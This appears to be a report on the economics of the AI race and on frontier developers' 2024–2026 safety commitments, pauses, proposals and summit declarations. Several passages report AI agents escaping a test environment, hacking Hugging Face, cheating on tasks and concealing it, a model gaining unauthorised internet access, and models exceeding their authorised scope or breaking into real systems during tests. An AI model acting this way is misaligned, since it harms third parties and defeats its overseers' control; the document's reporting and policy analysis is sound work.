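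Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. One explanation is that writing code is a small part of making software. Suppose it takes a third of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The rest of the work, such as testing and deciding what to build, takes as long as before. A release then takes 79 percent of the original time, so a team can produce only about 27 percent more releases.

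The effect on profits is even harder to find. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of firms reported that AI had any effect on their earnings. The others may have gained too little to notice, spent the savings on AI itself or passed them on to customers. When every firm in an industry uses the same tool, competition tends to turn its benefits into lower prices, so an early adopter profits only until its competitors catch up.

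Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity across a whole economy differ several-fold. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6 percent of tasks over ten years and cut their costs by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a total rise in productivity of about 0.66 percent over the decade. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD expected AI to add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States. Their forecast is higher partly because they assumed that AI would help with more tasks. Both forecasts predate the coding agents of 2026, so they may be too low. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe's relations with the United States, economists still disagree about how much AI has contributed to American growth.

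### Comparing adoption across countries

Governments often justify pushing for faster AI adoption with statistics about how far behind their countries are. CEPA writes that only 20 percent of businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025, compared with closer to 80 percent in the United States. However, the US Census Bureau puts the share of US businesses using AI in 2026 at about 22 percent.

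Both American figures can be accurate. The Census Bureau asks a broad sample of businesses, most of them small, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Figures near 80 percent usually come from surveys that ask managers, often at large companies, whether any part of their organisation uses AI.

The two methods can give very different adoption rates for the same economy. Suppose a country has 10 large firms with 500 workers each and 90 small firms with 10 workers each. Eight of the large firms use AI, as do 15 percent of the small ones. A survey of large firms gives an adoption rate of 80 percent, while a survey that counts every firm equally gives 21.5 percent. About 70 percent of workers work for a firm that uses AI.

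The Census figure is therefore a better, though imperfect, match for Europe's 20 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, leaves out businesses with fewer than ten workers, which tend to use AI less. That raises the European figure, so the United States may lead by more than two percentage points, but not by four to one. Neither survey measures how much work firms do with AI, so a business that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised its factory.

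### Ding's case for diffusion

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting a new technology widely may matter more to a country than having the companies that lead in it, which for AI means those that build the best models. Modelski and Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996) presents an older theory, that countries rise by dominating important new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. Ding thinks this theory doesn't account for how general-purpose technologies work. A technology such as electricity raises productivity in almost every industry, but only after decades of changes to factories, skills and habits. The country that adopts it most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it or has the leading companies.

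Ding argues that spreading a technology depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs, rather than a few brilliant scientists. He calls the schools, training and professional standards that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

Ding compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because machinery spread through many of its trades, helped by a large supply of skilled mechanics. France had excellent scientists but fewer people who could put machines to use. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, supported by broad training in mechanical engineering. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans feared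 that it would overtake them. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American industries used computers more widely and more Americans were trained in software.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) compared the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. Because these delays lasted decades, the finding is little help in estimating how much a country loses by being a year late.

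Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and the countries differed in much besides engineering education. The United States, for example, had more land, more natural resources and a larger domestic market than Britain or Germany. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry found in 1998 that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and raising productivity in services, rather than by improving its position in manufacturing. This finding fits poorly with an explanation centred on machine tools.

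AI might also spread differently from earlier technologies. If it can do the work of the engineers who would otherwise have adapted it, a large pool of trained people matters less. A foreign supplier can also withdraw a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers learned in the summer of 2026. Sellers of machine tools could not switch them off after the sale. A country that relies on foreign models therefore needs a second source, but that source may be an open model a few months behind the best.

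### What it costs to start a year late

Suppose AI adds 0.5 percent a year to a country's output for ten years, leaving it 5 percent higher from then on. A second country gets the same benefit but starts a year later.

| Year | Gain, starting on time | Gain, starting a year late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 11 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

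The late country produces 0.5 percent less in each of ten years, and the gap closes in the eleventh. Ignoring compounding and other growth, it loses about 5 percent of one year's output in total, or $50 billion for an economy that produces $1 trillion a year.

In this example, a one-year delay costs one year of the final gain, however long the gain takes to build up. With Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66 percent gain over a decade, the delay would cost 0.66 percent of one year's output. The real cost could be lower, because AI gets cheaper and a latecomer can avoid other countries' mistakes. It could also be much higher if the delay leaves a country without the skills or access it needs to catch up. For example, a country whose gain stays at 4 percent instead of reaching 5 percent loses 1 percent of its output every year.

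Suppose two companies sell AI in a market worth $100 billion a year. The first to arrive wins 70 percent of the customers, the second gets the other 30 percent, and nobody switches. The second company sells $40 billion less than the first every year. After ten years, it has sold $400 billion less, and the annual gap has not narrowed.

The loss shrinks quickly if customers reconsider. If a quarter of them choose again each year and split evenly between the two companies, the gap falls to $30 billion in the second year and $22.5 billion in the third, and the total over all years never exceeds $160 billion. If every customer chooses again after a year, the total is $40 billion. Nobody has measured how quickly customers switch on average. The evidence from Vercel suggests that they switch fast, but the fact that some firms couldn't function without their supplier suggests slower switching.

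### Where speed matters most

There is strong evidence that frontier developers' gains depend on their speed relative to rivals. They charge most for abilities that rivals don't yet have, their sales follow their newest models, and they have to pay their bills whether or not they grow. The evidence that the first company wins permanently is weaker, since OpenAI's early lead in revenue lasted only until 2026. But even when the lead keeps changing, a company that pauses is worse off, and the company in second place has a reason to keep going.

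The case for being first is weak for a country that mainly wants higher productivity. A country that adopts AI a year late loses some output, but it can mostly catch up if it can still buy good models and has people who know how to use them. National adoption plans may be sensible for other reasons, but they aren't evidence that a country must loosen the testing of frontier models to share in the economic gains.

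The main exception would be AI that speeds up its own development. Technical leads have faded so far because rivals could copy or rediscover each advance within months. If a leader's models did most of its research, its lead might grow instead. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's prospectus is a plan to achieve such self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Rijo, the company also expects that AI may soon dramatically accelerate its progress, though it has a commercial interest in investors believing this.

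Military power is another exception, because a small lead can matter even when the economic gap is trivial. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be decisive in war. Ding's evidence, which concerns economic growth over decades, can't rule this out, and neither can revenue or productivity statistics. A government that wants to be first for military reasons therefore needs a justification other than faster growth.

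## What leading AI companies promised and did

If a frontier developer loses sales whenever it slows down, its safety promises should weaken as the race gets closer. This has partly happened since 2024. Companies first promised restraint regardless of their rivals, but within two years OpenAI and Anthropic had both made some of their promises depend on what competitors did. In 2026, however, both slowed down without waiting for each other.

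### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

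AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess its models' risks before release, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. It also promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. If no precaution could keep a risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text doesn't mention competitors, so this promise applied however fast a rival was moving.

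The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It can also change its approach, as long as it explains the change publicly.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, four developers had agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

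The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed at least part of what they promised (announced in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Meta had published a safety framework earlier that month, while xAI had only a draft, which it finalised in August. By the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a framework and six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

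*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. The other two are probably IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

Competition doesn't explain the missing frameworks well. Writing a framework costs almost nothing compared with training a model, and the American companies with the most at stake in the frontier race all published theirs. Competition is more likely to affect what a framework requires, because a strict requirement could delay a product.

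Many frameworks require little that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field. But the paper also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

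Companies have also done better on promises that cost less to keep. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they did best at labelling AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst at securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

Some of what companies promised in Seoul has since become law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union.

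### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for weakening its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

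OpenAI reasons that an unsafe release by someone else raises the risk for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, restricting OpenAI's model prevents less harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

Two companies that both followed this clause couldn't keep lowering their safety standards indefinitely in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But a third company without such a rule could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. The most reckless player has a similar effect in Polborn's model.

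The test of overall risk also doesn't account for the combined effect of several developers' decisions. If five developers each calculate that relaxing their safeguards would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and each goes ahead because it considers that too small to matter, together they add about 5 points.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic now promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

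Under this policy, a company two months ahead could therefore delay for about two months, and a company level with its rivals wouldn't have to delay at all, so the promise weakens as the race gets closer. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader also waits for its rival to catch up, but both then keep to a safe speed, which no company can promise on its own.

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have a way to slow or temporarily stop AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI instead argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone". Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause were demanding and included the participation of "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" (quoted in Lawfare).

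The technology blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be right, though in Fudenberg and Koh's model sincere companies also have a reason to make such promises. The companies' behaviour later in 2026 is better evidence of their intentions, because they slowed down before anyone had met the conditions.

### Shorter reviews and a missing definition

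In 2025, OpenAI faced reports that it had shortened its safety reviews. It replied that its use of automated testing struck "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, since a computer can ask a model thousands of standard questions overnight. But it is less useful for finding kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's framework combines automated tests with slower "deep dives" by experts. But the company's safety advisers can approve a model without a deep dive if they think the automated results are sufficient. If OpenAI were in a hurry, it could therefore test less thoroughly without breaking its own rules.

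In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3. It changed that promise before the deadline arrived. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not finished defining ASL-4.

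Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later said that its current policy described the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but the policy lacked the detailed tests meant to give early warning of them. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up document linked from its website.

Neither case proves that competition caused the changes. Rules written in 2023 relied partly on guesses about later models, so even a company with no rivals might have revised them. Still, both changes made it easier to release a model on time.

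### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's models caused two security incidents in 2026, and the company stopped some of its work after each. In July, a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework.

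On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks on models it planned to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

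OpenAI said the new rules were part of a wider tightening of its standards and not only a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the breach exposed a basic gap, since nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

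On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI also built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it was holding back models such as this one when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

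The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), but gave no figure. Its sales stalled that autumn, but the cool reception of GPT-6.2 could explain that just as well as the pauses could.

OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, its president, Greg Brockman, said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to train its most capable models. With the same number of chips, a training run that used to take 50 days would now take 60. The pause was temporary, but OpenAI will need the extra computing power for every such run.

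Outsiders can verify the first incident better than the pauses. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has published a similar investigation of what OpenAI stopped or for how long. Customers could see that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had to rely on OpenAI's explanation of why.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not slow down with it. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day stop. OpenAI delayed some future models but kept selling its existing ones, and on 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Only a small group of vetted customers got access, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

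### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, it found that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

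On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people want.

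Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei said it could last longer if the work went slowly.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The company listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches, which is highly critical of Anthropic, believes the company did postpone something. But outsiders don't know the original start date, and Anthropic alone will decide when the safety work is finished.

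Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

A two-week wait probably makes little difference, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would speed up their work by 10 percent, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 12.7 days with the new one, so they would lose just over a day. They would lose more time if new models started to do most of the research themselves, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

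Outsiders can't easily check this rule either. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and one experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable. Amodei suggested that an outside evaluator could judge the difficult cases, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or to publish a log of how Anthropic used the model.

Investors didn't seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines, though part of the rise came from index funds that had to buy the shares that day. An earlier delay may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, but it fits the new version of its policy, under which a leader gives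 up some of its lead for safety.

Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. However, it held some newer models back from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

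### Four proposals for a common rule

People inside the industry spent the second half of 2026 asking for limits that would apply to every developer.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", employees' letter, July | Tools to slow automated AI development if necessary | An international effort with US government support |
| Amodei's essay, September | Outside evaluators in every frontier company, shared limits on the pace of progress, then agreements with China | Evaluators at first, governments later |
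| Amodei's essay, November | A US law, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | A government agency with the power to block models |
| Altman and Brockman's statement, 30 November | Limits on how far AI can surpass people, and proof of safeguards at each capability threshold | Not specified |

The employees' letter, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked only for the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project supports international coordination but suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better, because an international agreement could take much longer.

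Amodei's September essay began with a step companies could take on their own, which was to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops and let them publish their findings with limited restrictions. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

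Amodei preferred checkpoints to a fixed waiting period. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to show that it was safe in specific ways before going further. NDTV Profit reports that he also considered limits on the computers used for training, but thought companies could evade those limits more easily than they could evade tests of how a model behaves.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks that the benefits are large and that companies can build AI safely.

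The blogger Zvi thinks Amodei has not justified that last belief. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part, because the answer would show whether competition is Amodei's main reason for continuing.

OpenAI's statement came out on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, because every company would have to provide evidence of safeguards before going further. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. The scores would be comparable only if companies tested their models on the same text.

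Tech Trenches notes that the statement includes no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. A rival could therefore agree with every word and change nothing, so the statement doesn't yet give careful companies the assurance they want.

### Whom the rules would favour

Critics suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by making it expensive for newcomers to compete.

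Tech Trenches makes the same argument about Amodei's proposed law. A company that has just raised $81 billion by selling shares can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a wait of two or three months. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with far less money.

Anthropic's lobbying partly supports the critics' case. In October 2026, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this could cancel parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Two days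 later, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the section on state laws.

The November essay is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because two of its proposals would add to Anthropic's own costs. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the regulations.

His speed limit would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Suppose Anthropic were four months ahead of a company too far behind for the rule to cover. If Anthropic depended heavily on its newest model for research, a 90-day wait could shrink that lead by up to three months. The rule would help the other company catch up, at least until it got close enough to face the same wait.

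Tech Trenches considers the leaked bill a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants. The bill is better evidence in one respect, because a company risks little by publishing principles that have no sponsor in Congress. But a company can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer a law that suits its business, so evidence of self-interest doesn't show that its warnings are insincere.

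The Internet Governance Project (2026) sees a potentially troublesome link between frontier developers and US national security agencies. A federal order had just invited companies to let officials review powerful models before release. If officials depended on a few companies for such models, they might be reluctant to regulate those companies strictly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

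The accord covers more of the leading American companies than any promise Anthropic and OpenAI had made between themselves. This broader coverage matters because a company that accepts an auditor doesn't lose ground to rivals that also accept one. But the accord does not limit how fast any of them can develop AI, and in Gan's model companies use part of the benefit of extra safety work to develop it faster.

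Its value also depends on how much the auditors can see. Zvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Competition can therefore weaken even a voluntary audit, because the most useful information about a company's progress is also what its rivals most want to know.

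### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a pause. If two bakers agree to bake less bread, customers pay more. AI developers who agree to postpone their models also limit what they sell, even if they do it for safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such limits on output among the main legal concerns, along with price fixing, dividing up a market and exchanging sensitive information.

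Companies can cooperate in less risky ways. Six developers share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead also suggests that companies report accidents to one another and share computing power for safety research. He argues that legal uncertainty alone can discourage companies from cooperating, even if they would win in court. US regulators had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors until 2024.

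Well before 2026, researchers had worked out how a joint pause might operate. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop related work and notify the other developers, which would then stop theirs. They would all resume only after putting precautions in place. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or be required to by law. The voluntary version is safest under antitrust law but easiest to ignore, while a legal requirement would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

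Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before acting. Both positions are reasonable, because any company can pause alone, as OpenAI did, without an antitrust problem, but takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival that both will pause. A regulator might even treat a public offer to slow down if others do as an invitation to collude. Conditional commitments, which Fudenberg and Koh's model supports, may therefore need the government's permission.

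Companies also fail to coordinate for reasons other than antitrust law. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Lawfare attributes this to a lack of trust, since no company could be confident that the others would pause too.

### Competing to be safer

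Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

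OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators fits this account, because it came soon after Anthropic's and no law required it. The safety frameworks also spread from one company to the next, starting with Anthropic's in 2023.

Companies can also copy weaker promises. OpenAI introduced its clause about competitors in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made its pledge to pause depend on its lead. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was imitating OpenAI, but the change went in the opposite direction from the one Amodei describes.

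Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi doesn't think this is worth it, because he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety work because they think it will help them get a job there. If so, other companies would overestimate how much recruits care about safety. That might be good for safety, but it would make the hiring stories weaker evidence.

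The race to the top probably works best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company has a safety framework or an embedded evaluator. Finding out whether the company tested its latest model for three weeks or three months is much harder, so longer testing does less for its reputation.

### Incidents, rivals or shareholders

Security failures best explain when OpenAI paused. Its August and September pauses both followed one, and the second began around the time Anthropic was launching a new model. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have been unlikely to stop then. But OpenAI may not have acted mainly to protect the public, since another breach could also have brought lawsuits and driven away customers.

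Competition better explains how limited the pauses were. They were short and mostly affected future models, and both companies kept releasing products. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that AI companies could not deal with the risks alone and needed common safety standards, according to Outlook Business. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's 2026 policy, which makes the company's duty to delay depend on how far behind its rivals are, a condition that a company without rivals would have had no reason to include.

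The third possible explanation is that companies were trying to impress investors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. Tech Trenches found the same pattern later in the year. Amodei's September essay came 10 days before the launch of Opus 5.5, and his November essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

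These coincidences are less striking than they look, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events. From September through November 2026, it released new models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Of the 91 days in those three months, 70 were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had a 77 percent chance of falling that close to one.

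Investors can also make it harder to slow down. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that AI stocks fell in September after the industry's leaders called for restraint. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public listing. OpenAI therefore can't have staged its pauses for an imminent listing, though it still had private investors to reassure.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the hardest case to explain. It followed no particular incident and may have given rivals time to catch up, which counts against a purely competitive motive. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, many of which want a careful supplier, and better protection against theft also keeps its technology away from competitors. The company could have delayed because it was worried about catastrophe or because it wanted to protect its model weights.

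## What governments signed at international summits

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits that would bind their rivals too. Only governments can impose such limits across borders. Governments have met at AI summits since 2023, but the declarations they signed there have no legal force. The declarations were mainly about danger in 2023, but by 2026 they were mainly about access to AI and its adoption. One explanation is that governments stopped discussing safety because each was afraid of falling behind.

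### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they worried most about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

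The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks, base their national policies on it and support a network of safety researchers. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, for example by testing them. On growth, they agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They also agreed to meet again in 2024, but set no other dates.

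A government statement to the UK Parliament describes two practical results of the summit period: the first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models, and a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which later became the *International AI Safety Report*.

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). China did not join them. The ministers were more specific about danger than the governments at Bletchley had been. They said models could pose severe risks if they could help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if they could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

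The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to set their own thresholds.

The ministers in Seoul also gave innovation and inclusivity a section each. They wanted more AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and easier access to AI resources for small firms and universities. Governments added a good deal about growth at this summit while also becoming more precise about safety.

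None of this was binding. The ministers "recognized" their role in managing risks and "planned" to share testing methods, but accepted no penalty for failing to do so.

### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025. More than 1,000 people attended, from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract investment, and France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion. The organisers also replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action".

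Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), according to the official list. Press counts are slightly higher. The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, and make AI environmentally sustainable. They announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

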